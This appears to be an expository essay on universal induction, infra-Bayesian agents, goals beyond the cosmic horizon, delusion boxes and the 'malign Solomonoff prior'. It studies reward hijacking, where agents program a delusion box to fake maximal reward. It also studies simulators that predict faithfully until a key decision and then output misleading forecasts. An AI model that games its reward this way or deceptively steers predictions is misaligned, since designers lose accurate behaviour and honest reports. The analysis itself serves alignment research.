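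Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, works with the set itself. An *incomplete model* is a convex set of probability distributions over sequences, one that contains every mixture of its members. For any countable list of such models, she proves that some forecaster's predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. For the copied bits, the forecaster's probability that the next pair will match tends to 1, as does its probability for the pair any fixed number of places ahead. This holds even if the odd bits are chosen by an opponent who sees the forecasts.

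Her construction is a kind of betting market. Gamblers bet against the forecaster, who sets the odds so that the gamblers as a group can't make a profit, whatever happens. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such odds exist, so no single gambler can win more than a limited amount. One gambler can bet on the copying. If the forecaster kept giving each match a probability of 0.9, a gambler who paid 0.9 for a ticket worth 1 would gain 0.1 on every pair. The total would reach 100 after a thousand pairs and keep growing without limit. The forecaster can only prevent this by moving its probability towards 1.

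For predicting only the next bit, the copying rule is an instance of an older method called *sleeping experts*, in which each expert makes predictions only at some steps. Incomplete models can also restrict a prediction without fixing it. In one of Kosoy's examples, the symbols 0, 1 and 2 each have a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This describes any process seen through a sensor that replaces the true symbol with a random one 30% of the time. Her theorem also covers rules that give probabilities for the selected bits instead of their exact values, the case that Lattimore and colleagues left open for Solomonoff induction.

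The guarantee is also weaker than Solomonoff's because it gives no rate of convergence and holds only for a chosen forecasting horizon, whereas a Bayesian predictor with a true hypothesis eventually makes reliable forecasts over any length of time. Kosoy also sets aside how much computation the forecaster needs.

### Acting on a partial hypothesis

An agent has to choose actions as well as make forecasts. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, starts with a prior over sets of distributions. Within a set, the agent gives its members no weights and judges each plan by its worst expected result:

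$$\underline{E}[f]=\min_{\mu\in\text{set}}E_\mu[f]$$

where $f$ is the reward. If the true environment lies in one of the sets, the agent is supposed to learn this and do at least as well as that set guarantees.

Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with a probability of one half of "yes". A very good predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins \$1.10 and a wrong one loses \$1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But he has both answers right only a quarter of the time, and in all other cases Omega can ask a question that he gets wrong. His real expectation is

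$$\tfrac14\times1.10-\tfrac34\times1=-0.475$$

so he loses about 48 cents per round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has no fixed opinion about how Omega chooses. Her set includes the worst case, in which betting loses money, so she declines.

Her caution can mean turning down profitable bets. Suppose someone offers the same stakes on the odd bits of the copied sequence, and 60% of them are 1s. Betting on 1 would earn 26 cents a round on average. An agent whose only hypothesis is the copying rule always declines, because the rule leaves open that the next odd bit is certain to be 0. If the agent also gives prior weight to the hypothesis that the odd bits come from a coin with a 60% chance of 1, it accepts the first bet only if this weight is above 79%. It would bet on the even bits with or without the coin hypothesis.

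Learning from observations is also harder with sets. Kosoy explains that conditioning every distribution in the set on a new observation can make an agent abandon a plan that it was right to adopt. For example, let one bit be a fair coin toss, and suppose the agent knows nothing about a second bit. Betting on heads at the same stakes is worth 5 cents. Then someone tells the agent whether the two bits match. If they match, the worst case is a loss of \$1, because under one distribution in the set the second bit is certain to be tails, so the toss must be tails too. If they don't match, the worst case is the same, because under another distribution the second bit is certain to be heads. The agent would refuse the bet whichever it heard, although it knew beforehand that it would hear one or the other.

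In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe the remedy, in which the agent stores a number $b$ with each distribution $\mu$ for what its plan would have earned if it had observed something else. After an observation $L$, the agent keeps only the part of $\mu$ that agrees with $L$, without rescaling it, and adds the expected reward from the excluded part to $b$. In the example, suppose the agent learns that the bits match. If the second bit was certain to be tails, the bet loses with a weight of one half, which costs 50 cents, but the plan would have earned 55 cents had the bits differed. If the second bit was certain to be heads, the two amounts are swapped. Betting is still worth 5 cents in either case. The agent sticks to its plan because refusing now would give up the gain and keep the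 loss in the worst case, for a value of minus 50 cents.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind. It had a lower worst-case loss than standard learning agents in an environment that was partly unknown in this sense. It handles only decision problems without a changing state, so it cannot yet predict the copied bits, where the right forecast depends on the previous bit.

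## Light and a ship beyond the cosmic horizon: what is never observed

A short program can describe something that the predictor will never observe. This is the reverse of the copied sequence, where the predictor observed bits that no program could compute.

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines sending a photon, a particle of light, into one of the great voids between clusters of galaxies, where it will probably never hit anything. Nothing can catch up with it. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so the space between the photon and us will eventually grow faster than light can cross it, and no message about the photon could then reach us. The photon is then beyond the cosmic horizon, and nothing that happens to it can affect our observations. Yudkowsky asks whether it still exists.

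### Why deleting the photon takes extra instructions

Yudkowsky first answers that a vanishing photon would violate the conservation of energy. A commenter on his post objects that this law rests on experiments and we would have to give it up if energy could vanish. The objection is fair, because no experiment has followed a photon past the horizon. The argument therefore needs a reason to extend the law to places nobody can check, and program length provides one.

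A program that simulates the universe can apply the same laws $F$ at every step:

$$\text{state}_{t+1}=F(\text{state}_t)$$

These laws keep the photon moving without mentioning it. A program that removes the photon at the horizon needs a second operation:

$$\text{state}_{t+1}=D\big(F(\text{state}_t)\big)$$

The routine $D$ has to find the observer, work out which regions can never again send it a signal, and erase their contents. Suppose $D$ takes 100 bits to write. The deleting program then has $2^{-100}$ times the weight of the simpler one, so the odds against it are about $10^{30}$ to 1. Both programs predict the same observations, so these odds never change.

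Yudkowsky concludes that laws add to a theory's complexity, but "extra quarks are free". He distinguishes the *implied invisible* from the *additional invisible*. The photon's continued existence is implied, because it follows from laws we already accept on the evidence of things we can see. Believing without reason that a monster ate the photon beyond the horizon, or that it hit a speck of dust there, is an additional belief that needs its own bits. A belief that such things happen in general would add a law, and a belief that it happened once would add an event.

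Ordinary physics and the known density of dust can also imply a collision, but only with some probability. If they give the photon a one in a thousand chance of hitting dust, we should assign the collision that probability. The belief that this particular photon did collide would be additional.

### From a program to a belief about photons

Solomonoff induction assigns weights to programs and probabilities to observations. As another commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out, it "doesn't even mention photons". Reasoning about the photon takes two steps, finding the laws and then applying them, and Solomonoff induction covers only the first.

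The second step is harder than it looks, because a program can contain the right laws without computing the photon's later path. For example, a toy universe might consist of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends on its own present value and those of its two neighbours. The observer sees only one cell. One program computes the whole row at every step. Another works backwards, so to find the observed cell's value at step 20, it computes the values of three cells at step 19, each of which requires three values at step 18, and so on back to the starting row.

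The backward program contains the same law and may be just as short. It never computes a pulse that has moved too far away to influence the observed cell, and it needs no instruction to delete the pulse. It is very slow, looking up starting values about 3.5 billion times for only 41 different cells, but the universal prior doesn't penalize running time. Some programming languages also compute a value only when another computation uses it, so on a reference machine that works this way, even a program written in the forward style might skip the pulse.

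The claim that deletion takes extra instructions therefore holds only for programs that run the whole universe forwards. Yudkowsky's conclusion can still hold, because both programs contain the same law, and applying it to the pulse gives the pulse's location. But then the reason to believe in the pulse is that the law is true everywhere, which is a claim about the world that the weights alone don't contain.

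Yudkowsky later suggested, in *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), that a statement can be true or false if it concerns something we can reach by following causal links in either direction. We can't see a spaceship that has crossed the horizon, but we saw the shipyard that built it. On this view, the statement that the ship still exists is true, though nobody can test it. His example of a false untestable statement is that particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003.

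Several commenters question whether causes are part of the world or only a tool for observers who know too little to predict everything. The dispute matters because the proposal relies on causal links to connect our words to the ship. Solomonoff induction can't settle it, since accounts of the world with and without causal links may predict the same observations.

### Priors that charge for time or memory

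A different prior could favour deletion. Schmidhuber's *speed prior* counts a program's running time against it as well as its length. In Hibbard (2011), *Model-based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard notes a practical advantage: under the speed prior, one can find the most probable program for a history in a finite computation, which is impossible under the universal prior. A simple prior of this type gives a program $p$ with running time $t(p)$ the weight

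$$\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p)}$$

Doubling the running time then carries the same penalty as adding one bit to the program. The 100-bit routine $D$ would reduce the total penalty only if it made the program more than about $10^{30}$ times faster. Dropping one photon saves almost no running time. Even if $D$ removed all but one of $10^{11}$ galaxies, and the running time fell in proportion, the speedup would offset only about 37 of the 100 bits that $D$ adds.

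The same calculation applies to memory if each doubling carries a one-bit penalty. One of Yudkowsky's commenters suspects that the prior should include a mild penalty for memory. The commenter thinks it would make no difference to most judgements but might determine which of two interpretations of quantum mechanics is favoured, one that keeps every possible outcome of a measurement or one that keeps only one.

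A penalty of one bit per memory cell would be far harsher. It would favor deletion as soon as that freed more than 100 cells, and a galaxy takes up far more than that. But the result depends on how one measures memory. The photon was already in the simulation before it reached the horizon, so deleting it later can't reduce the program's peak memory use up to that point, and can only free space for something else.

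Yudkowsky gives a historical reason to distrust a penalty on theories for how much they say the universe contains. The universe has repeatedly turned out to be larger than people thought, so a rule that counted stars or galaxies against a theory would have been wrong again and again. This is good evidence against a large penalty, but weaker evidence against a small one, which a modest amount of data would have outweighed in every such case.

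One can also imagine a simulator who runs our universe on a limited computer and computes only what somebody sees. Most such shortcuts are risky, because people may later look more closely and the details have to fit what they saw before. Deleting things beyond the horizon is the safest shortcut, since nobody will ever check. This would save the simulator electricity, but the universal prior ignores electricity use. It would weight the hypothesis only by the length of a program that produces the simulator's world and picks out our observations within it.

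### Ten coins that nobody sees land

So far the laws have determined everything that happens to the photon. Suppose instead that ten fair coins land beyond the horizon and the laws don't determine the results. A deterministic program that includes the coins has to specify each result, which takes one bit per coin.

Let a program of $\ell$ bits reproduce all our observations without the ten coins, and assume for the moment that leaving them out takes no extra instructions. There are $2^{10}$ possible sets of results, and so 1,024 programs that include the coins, each with $\ell+10$ bits. Their total weight is

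$$2^{10}\times2^{-(\ell+10)}=2^{-\ell}$$

which is exactly the weight of the program without the coins. Each particular set of results gets 1/1,024 of the total, as it should for fair coins. Any one program has to pay for the unobserved results, but the sum over all of them doesn't.

Leaving the coins out usually takes extra instructions. If the same law governs coins on Earth, the program already contains that law, and a program in which no coins land beyond the horizon needs an exception of, say, 30 bits.

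| Hypothesis about the distant coins | Bits per program | Number of programs | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| They land with one particular set of results | $\ell+10$ | 1 | $2^{-(\ell+10)}$ |
| They land, with any results | $\ell+10$ | 1,024 | $2^{-\ell}$ |
| An exception removes them | $\ell+30$ | 1 | $2^{-(\ell+30)}$ |

The hypothesis that the coins land in some way is about a billion times as probable as the hypothesis with the exception. With 1,000 coins instead of ten, this ratio stays the same, but each program that specifies the results has $\ell+1{,}000$ bits, which makes it much longer than the program with the exception.

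Someone who believes only the shortest program would therefore conclude that chance stops at the horizon. A similar, equally strange exception could make every distant coin land heads. Hutter's rule of choosing the shortest pair of programs has this problem in its deterministic form but not in its probabilistic form, where unobserved random events drop out of the calculation. Hibbard also prefers to model a random world with a single program that makes random choices, and considers a distribution over deterministic programs arguably more complex.

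### A ship whose fate makes no difference to its senders' observations

One commenter asks why this matters if people who believe that nothing exists beyond the horizon expect the same experiences as everyone else. Yudkowsky replies with a decision that depends on the belief. Suppose we can launch a ship at nearly the speed of light towards a distant supercluster, where its passengers will found a colony. By the time they arrive, the expansion of the universe will prevent any message from coming back. Is it worth launching the ship for the sake of the people who will live there?

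Suppose that launching costs the senders 1 unit of value and that a thriving colony is worth 100. In program $A$ the ship arrives, and in program $B$ it vanishes at the horizon. Both print the same observations whether or not the senders launch. The expected value of launching is

$$100\cdot P(A)-1$$

so they should launch if $P(A)$ is above one per cent. If $B$ needs a 100-bit exception, the expected value is almost exactly 99. On a reference machine that had the exception built in and needed 100 bits to remove it, the expected value would be almost exactly $-1$. No later evidence could show which machine gave the better advice. The odds between such programs made no difference as long as the only task was to forecast observations, but here they decide whether people should build a ship.

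AIXI would have no reason to launch in either case. Its reward is part of its percepts, and no percept depends on what happens to the colony, so launching would only reduce its reward by 1 unit. If someone gave it 2 units of reward for each launch, it would launch, but it would be equally willing to launch an empty hull for the same reward.

The colony affects none of the senders' future observations, so on the usual account it isn't part of their relevant environment. Yet it is the reason they would launch the ship. A commenter makes the same point with an example that doesn't involve cosmology, in which someone suffers in a sealed box that then destroys all evidence of what happened. Most people would want to prevent this, even though they could never observe the difference.

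### The delusion box

Goals about observations can also go wrong when the agent could observe what its designers care about. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), add a *delusion box* to the environment. The rest of the environment sends out an observation $o^e_t$, the box changes it, and the agent receives

$$o_t=d(o^e_t)$$

The agent chooses the function $d$ as part of its action. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything.

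They compare four agents that differ in what they try to maximise. An agent that maximises reward can have the box show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than $P$ per step, and not using it is worth less than $P\bar r+(1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

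$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent needs to be about 67% confident that the box works if it would otherwise earn 0.5 per step, and about 91% confident if it would otherwise earn 0.9.

The agent that pursues a goal counts the goal as achieved when it receives certain observations, and prefers to achieve it sooner. Suppose the box can produce those observations in five steps, while achieving the goal without the box takes twelve. Each step of delay halves the value, so the agent will use the box once its probability for the box exceeds $2^{5-12}$, which is less than one per cent. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly has the box show something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone most of the time, because it can learn more from the world outside than from a program it wrote itself.

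Ring and Orseau offer these as arguments rather than full proofs, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to become confident about the box. The agents make no prediction errors. The reward-maximiser knows that the box produces its reward, and may still receive accurate information about everything else. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes AIXI's fate in the same terms, as an "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking".

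An agent that wanted to *see* a thriving colony could therefore have the box show it one instead of sending the ship. Even an accurate sensor would not help with a colony beyond the horizon, because no signal from the colony could reach the sensor.

### Giving utility to programs

Alex Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, proposes to value what happens in the world instead of what the agent sees. A program $q$ and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, so the utility $u$ can depend on both. The agent then chooses

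$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}u(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $U$ is still the universal machine. In AIXI's own rule, every program that returns the same percepts receives the same reward, so one can add up the weights first and multiply by the reward afterwards. Here the programs $A$ and $B$ return the same percepts but have different utilities, so $u$ has to stay inside the sum over programs.

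The universal prior can be written using programs or using probability rules over observations. The two versions are interchangeable for prediction, but they differ for an agent that cares about things it never observes. Only programs have internal states, so an agent can care about what a program writes to memory that never affects the output. A commenter on *Save the princess*, a post about utility functions for AIXI, therefore accepts the version with probability rules only if each rule, together with the observations, determines everything that happens in the environment.

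Mennen's utility function $u$ has to identify the colony in a program's computation. A program that runs the universe forwards might contain some pattern of memory that represents the colonists, but one that works backwards from the observations never computes them. If $u$ depends only on what a program has computed, it will treat the second program as a world without a colony, although both programs contain the same laws. To treat them alike, $u$ would have to extract the laws and compute their consequences.

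Mennen also assumes that utilities are bounded above and below, because otherwise the sum might not converge. An example from Yudkowsky shows why bounds matter for invisible things. In the example, undetectable demons will torture an unimaginably large number of people if you ever say the word "Niblick". The demons are an additional invisible, and the hypothesis that they exist has a tiny prior probability. But a short program can specify so many victims that their suffering outweighs the low probability. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with probability $2^{-100}$ can change the expected utility of an action by at most $2^{-100}$.

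Another commenter on *Save the princess* raises a deeper problem, which arises if the real world is too complex for any program. Solomonoff induction can still predict at least as well as any computable method, but the utility function evaluates only programs that have predicted observations well, not the real world itself. Those programs may be wrong about the things the agent cares about. The predictor for the copied sequence, for example, learns the even bits without any correct model of where the odd bits come from.

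### Hibbard's agent that keeps its eyes open

Hibbard's proposal is similar but uses a learned model. His agent first finds the most probable program $q$ for its history $h$, then works out the probability of each sequence $z$ of the program's hidden states, and averages the utility over these:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

He compares this to his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from this belief rather than from what he sees.

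In his worked example, the environment has three bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is 1 if exactly one of the old $r$ and $v$ was 1, and 0 otherwise, but one time in a hundred it is flipped. The agent can see $s$ and $v$, or it can switch on a delusion box and choose what it sees. It guesses the value of $r$, which it never sees directly, and scores a point whenever it is right.

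The agent can infer that the environment contains at least a third, hidden bit, because its observations usually run through a cycle of seven steps and two bits can have only four combinations. Hibbard argues that with enough training the agent will very probably learn the correct rules.

It then has no reason to use the delusion box, which would show it pleasant images but earn it fewer points. As long as it watches, it knows $r$, because $r$ is the value of $s$ that it saw one step before. If it blinds itself, it has to calculate $r$ from old observations, which becomes less and less reliable because $s$ occasionally reverses. After 100 steps of blindness, its guess would be right only about 66% of the time.

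Hibbard proves this for his example and doesn't claim a general theorem. If the environment had no reversals, an agent that had learned the rules could calculate $r$ forever and would gain nothing from further observation. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the choice of utility function also matters, because the state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors. A utility function can therefore depend on the hidden state and still assign the maximum to any state in which a sensor has fixed the reward at 1. The paper records Hibbard's reply that his functions are "different in spirit" from such functions.

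Hibbard's method leads to sensible choices about the colony ship up to the launch. An agent that cares about the colony would want to test the engines and the hull, because a crack would lower the probability that the colonists arrive. It would not want a delusion box that showed a perfect hull, because the false picture would leave it less sure of the ship's real condition. After the ship crosses the horizon, the agent can no longer improve its estimate by observing the ship.

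The agent's model also has to be accurate. Hibbard remarks in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in simpler ways than by deluding itself. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. That kind of error has observable consequences, but the agent can never observe the consequences of an error about the far side of the horizon, so it could keep sending ships to their destruction for as long as it exists.

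### When the world model changes

Hibbard's utility function starts as a description, such as "the variable that is not observed", which the agent must match to something in the model it learns. If nothing fits, or several things do, the agent doesn't know what to value. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies the related problem of an agent whose goal is defined in one model and who then switches to a better model. His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum theory, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly separate objects.

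His solution is to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, then apply the old utility function to the result. He looks for translations in both directions that make the two models' predictions of state changes and observations match as closely as possible. In a test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five positions. The best translation from ten runs matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and splits the new middle position about evenly between the two old inner positions, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

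This works because the agent can see when it is at an end of the corridor. Suppose instead that the old model has two final states beyond the horizon, one with a thriving colony and one with a dead one. Neither sends any signal, and the ship is equally likely to end up in either. De Blanc requires the translation to ignore the names of states and use only the structure of the models. Swapping the two final states leaves that structure unchanged, so a translation that turns the thriving colony into the dead one scores the same as the correct translation. If the ship arrived safely nine times out of ten, the agent could tell the two states apart by their probabilities, but it would be identifying the thriving colony only as the more likely outcome.

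### Goals that no experiment can test

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Kosoy distinguishes rewards that an agent doesn't perceive from rewards that nothing could ever reveal. As an example of the first, she describes Alice in Dominica, who donates to a charity that prevents malaria in Africa. Alice may never see the person she saves, but she could in principle travel there and find out.

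Kosoy gives a problem with two actions in which the agent always receives the same observation. Under one hypothesis only the first action earns a point, and under the other only the second does. An agent that considers both equally likely expects half a point per step whatever it does, while an agent that knew the truth would earn a full point. The first agent can never close this gap, because no experiment gives it evidence about which hypothesis is true. Kosoy compares having a goal that depends on unobservable rewards to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition makes no difference to anything in the world.

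Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to *instrumental states*, which are much like the states that predict an acting agent's observations. Two conditions of the world count as the same instrumental state if no experiment could tell them apart. She proves that for every suitable reward function on these states, there is an experiment whose average result equals the reward. Running the experiment can do damage. In her example, an agent that wants paperclips makes them from metal inside a closed box, and opening the box's window to look at the paperclips ruins them. The agent has to keep the window shut most of the time and rely on what it learned the few times it looked.

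A colony beyond the horizon doesn't meet this condition, since a thriving colony and a dead one lead to the same future observations. Kosoy recognises a drawback to excluding such goals. She describes a robot bodyguard that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. Its sacrifice makes sense because of what happens after its last observation. One way to allow such rewards is to give up any guarantee that the agent will learn to do well. Kosoy also suggests giving the agent an outside adviser who knows which actions are dangerous. She thinks it plausible that one could then prove such a guarantee, even if the rewards after the agent's death are arbitrary.

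The ship problem is less hopeless than Kosoy's problem with two actions, where nothing the agent can observe has any bearing on which action earns the reward. The senders can test other ships nearby, and the simplest laws that fit those tests also apply beyond the horizon. This gives them a reasonable expectation about the colony, though no experiment could correct it.

### The case for keeping goals on observations

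AIXI's goal depends only on observations, and the set of possible observations stays the same when the agent changes its model, so the goal never needs translating. De Blanc mentions this advantage but finds AIXI's approach unsatisfactory because a reward signal is "only a proxy" for what the designers want. With such a goal, the agent's choices also don't depend on the odds between programs with the same output, which no evidence can correct.

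Its defenders can go further and argue that they lose nothing. *Save the princess* shows that for any utility function on programs, there is one on histories of actions and observations that leads to the same choices. One takes all programs that fit a history and averages their utilities according to their weights:

$$u(h)=\frac{\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,u(q,a_{1:m})}{\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

In the ship example, a history with a launch gets a value of about 99, and one without a launch gets 0, so the agent launches the ship even though its utility depends only on its own actions and observations. Kosoy makes the same replacement by treating the expected value of an unseen reward as a reward that the agent perceives. She notes that this leaves expected utility the same but changes the measure of regret. In the two-action problem, regret falls to zero because the agent is now compared with one that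 also acts as if it did not know which action is rewarded.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) develops the theory of such utility functions and proves that AIXI has a best policy for any *continuous* utility function on histories, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose that ships improve every year, so that a first launch in year $t$ is worth $1-1/t$. Waiting another year always raises the value of the launch, but an agent that always waits never launches and gets nothing.

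Wyeth and Hutter also have to assign a value to histories that end because a program stops producing output. The end of a history can be read as the agent's death or as ignorance about what comes next, and the choice can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action earns 1 point per step, while a risky one earns 2 points but has an even chance of ending the interaction first. Points at each step count half as much as points at the step before. If the end means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, and the agent assumes the worst continuation among those with rewards of 1 or 2, the risky action is worth 4/3, so it is the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to death.

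Utilities on histories can therefore reproduce the senders' choice, but someone has to specify those utilities. *Save the princess* takes its title from an example in which designers reward observations that look like the rescue of a princess, and the agent finds it easier to rescue one in a video game than a real one. The averaged function avoids this mistake only if the utilities on programs are correct. It is also harder to compute, because the weights in its denominator are incomputable, so the average generally cannot be approximated from below even if each program's utility can.

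The value of 99 for a launch comes from program $A$, in which the ship arrives and people live at the other end. Someone who didn't represent the colony at all couldn't calculate that number. The averaged function moves the colony from the agent's model of the world into its utility function, where it still has to be worked out from the laws.

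## Civilisations that simulate the observer: influence from other possible worlds

In a 2016 blog post, the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that a universal predictor's forecasts may also depend on beings who, unlike the colonists beyond the horizon, were never part of its world. Some short programs describe universes in which life evolves. The inhabitants of such a universe might produce a string that matches somebody else's observations, to influence anyone who uses the universal prior to predict those observations.

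Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), introduces the idea with a toy programming language. It works like Python, except that the programmer has to type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Python has a command that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything long in the toy language is to put ordinary Python in quotes and run it. Similarly, the shortest program for our observations might produce them indirectly, by simulating another universe.

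### How the simulators would do it

Suppose the task is to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person's room, the Earth or the whole universe, and read off the keystrokes. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. That would take far longer to run, but running time does not affect a program's weight in the universal prior.

The other universe needs simple laws. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A program for it takes between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. If evolution produces agents with goals somewhere on such a grid, they may spread and gradually gain control of much of it.

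The program must also specify which part of the universe to print, for instance one cell at regular intervals. The inhabitants can't observe what it prints, because printing has no effect on their world. But they can work out the simplest rules for choosing what to print and write their message in the places those rules would select. Xu suggests the region around the cells that were on at the beginning. The inhabitants can also write the message in many places at once.

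Next, they have to decide whose observations to copy. They would look for worlds in which someone is about to base an important decision on the universal prior. Xu gives the admittedly contrived example of someone deciding which program to write and run next. Beings who controlled that forecast might get themselves written into the other world. They copy the observer's data faithfully until the decision has to be made, and then output whatever serves their purpose.

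A program can predict correctly and then switch without extra code for the switch. The program that deleted the photon at the horizon was longer because it needed a special routine. Here the inhabitants choose to switch, and their choice follows from the laws and the starting pattern.

### Comparing the weights

Let $w$ be the weight of the natural program for our recording, which runs our laws of physics and locates our camera. Let $Z$ be the total weight of the natural programs for all recordings on which somebody bases an important decision, and $s$ the total weight of the programs whose inhabitants succeed in controlling the output for this purpose. If they spread their copies over the important recordings in proportion to the natural weights, ours gets a share of $w/Z$. The ratio of the simulators' weight to the natural program's weight is then

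$$\frac{s\cdot w/Z}{w}=\frac{s}{Z}$$

The complexity of our own recording cancels out of the comparison, so the simulators dominate if a random program is more likely to be one of theirs than to print an important recording in the natural way.

Nobody knows either number, but invented figures show how the comparison works. We can assume that both universes have the same laws and equally simple beginnings, so these contribute equally to both sides of the comparison.

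| What the program has to specify, beyond the laws | Natural camera | Deliberate copy |
|---|---|---|
| Where to read and how to decode it | 1,000 bits | 100 bits |
| That inhabitants evolve and want to do this | – | 10 bits |
| That they write in the right place and code | – | 20 bits |
| That they copy this recording, out of a trillion | – | 40 bits |
| Total | 1,000 bits | 170 bits |

The natural camera takes many bits to specify because the program has to recognise an ordinary hard disk in a universe that wasn't arranged to make it easy to find. The simulators can choose a place that is easy to specify. With these figures, they have an advantage of 830 bits, or odds of about $10^{250}$ to 1.

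Xu estimates 4 bytes for the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for the reading rule. He rounds the total up to 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. He compares this with at least a megabyte of information that we would have observed before making an important decision with the prior. This comparison overstates the simulators' advantage, because a natural program needn't spell out that megabyte either, and Hutter's lower guess for our laws of physics was only 2,000 bytes. It is also unknown whether a starting pattern of 64 cells can lead to intelligent life.

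Critics can also argue that the table assigns too many bits to the camera. A program could search its universe for recordings on which somebody bases an important decision, and print one of them. If the search routine took 120 bits, picking out our recording would bring the total to 160, ten bits less than the deliberate copy. The simulators would then have about a thousandth of the camera's weight. Defenders can answer that "important decision" is very hard to define in code, whereas evolved beings who want influence already have the concept. Those beings could also build a signal that is easier to find than anything natural. I can't see how to settle this without writing the programs.

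The simulators' influence depends more on the share of easily described places they control than on the number of simulations they run. In a comment that Cole Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wei Dai imagines a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of us, each with roughly the weight of the real thing. Wyeth denies that this multiplies the total weight by a trillion. A program has to specify which simulation it reads, and picking one out of a trillion equally accessible simulations takes about 40 bits, which cancels the factor of a trillion.

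### What the error bound allows

The convergence theorem limits how often this can go wrong. If the natural program takes 17,000 bits, the predictor will make at most about 24,000 wrong guesses, however long it watches. In his review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth argues that enough data must therefore eliminate the simulators' influence in any computable world, though nobody can calculate how much.

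However, the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur. Suppose the simulators start with a lead of 830 bits, and at each important decision half of their remaining weight goes to a false prediction, while they predict perfectly in between. The forecast at those decisions is then fifty-fifty where it should have been nearly certain. Each false prediction eliminates the programs that made it and halves the simulators' weight, so they can do this about 830 times before the natural program catches up. Christiano replies to Wentworth that the simulators can save their false predictions for important decisions where feedback never arrives or arrives too late to undo the damage.

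Wei Dai suggests that the simulators could maintain their weight by ending each simulation after they intervene and starting a new one from an untouched copy. This can't work forever, because the programs that read the later simulations were in the prior from the start and their total weight is finite. The simulators can only choose how to spread that weight over time. Wyeth adds that specifying the moment of intervention also takes bits. Fewer than $2^k$ moments have descriptions shorter than $k$ bits, so moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes. He expects the predictor to learn eventually that nobody will intervene, but this could take many years because the complexity of a date grows very slowly.

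Wentworth points out that the theorem doesn't cover AIXI, whose actions affect its later data. For example, an agent might believe that simulators will punish it for a certain action. If it always avoids that action, it never finds out whether they would. Wyeth notes that threats can therefore stay credible for longer than promises, because the agent sees when a promise is broken.

### Can the simulators predict us?

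The simulators live inside a program, and no program can compute the universal prior. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist concludes that they can't simulate anyone who uses the exact prior, so they can influence it but can't know how anyone will use it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour fast programs, because a program that runs an entire universe takes too long. The simulators' own program is extremely slow, so they couldn't influence the approximation.

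A complete simulation of the observer is also recursive if the observer's method considers the simulators' universe, because the simulation then contains the simulators, who are simulating the observer, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above, so the simulators may see which of their outputs mattered only long after producing them.

One commenter replies that influence doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert among a government's ten advisers can guess what will win its trust without simulating it. Chess programs also play well when they treat moves far ahead as random. nostalgebraist accepts that rough reasoning might be enough, but doubts that one can ignore the errors. The simulators' approximation contains people with a cruder approximation, who may be reasoning about a still cruder one. Small errors can change such a system completely, much as a very thin layer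 of air around a wing changes the forces on it.

The participants then discuss *reflective oracles*, a mathematical device that lets programs query the probable behaviour of other programs that use the same device. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when a definite answer would make itself false. One participant suspects that messages sent through such a system would turn into noise. Another replies that if only two of $2^{100}$ possible messages are consistent, the system has conveyed 99 bits. Neither has a formal model of the simulators' case.

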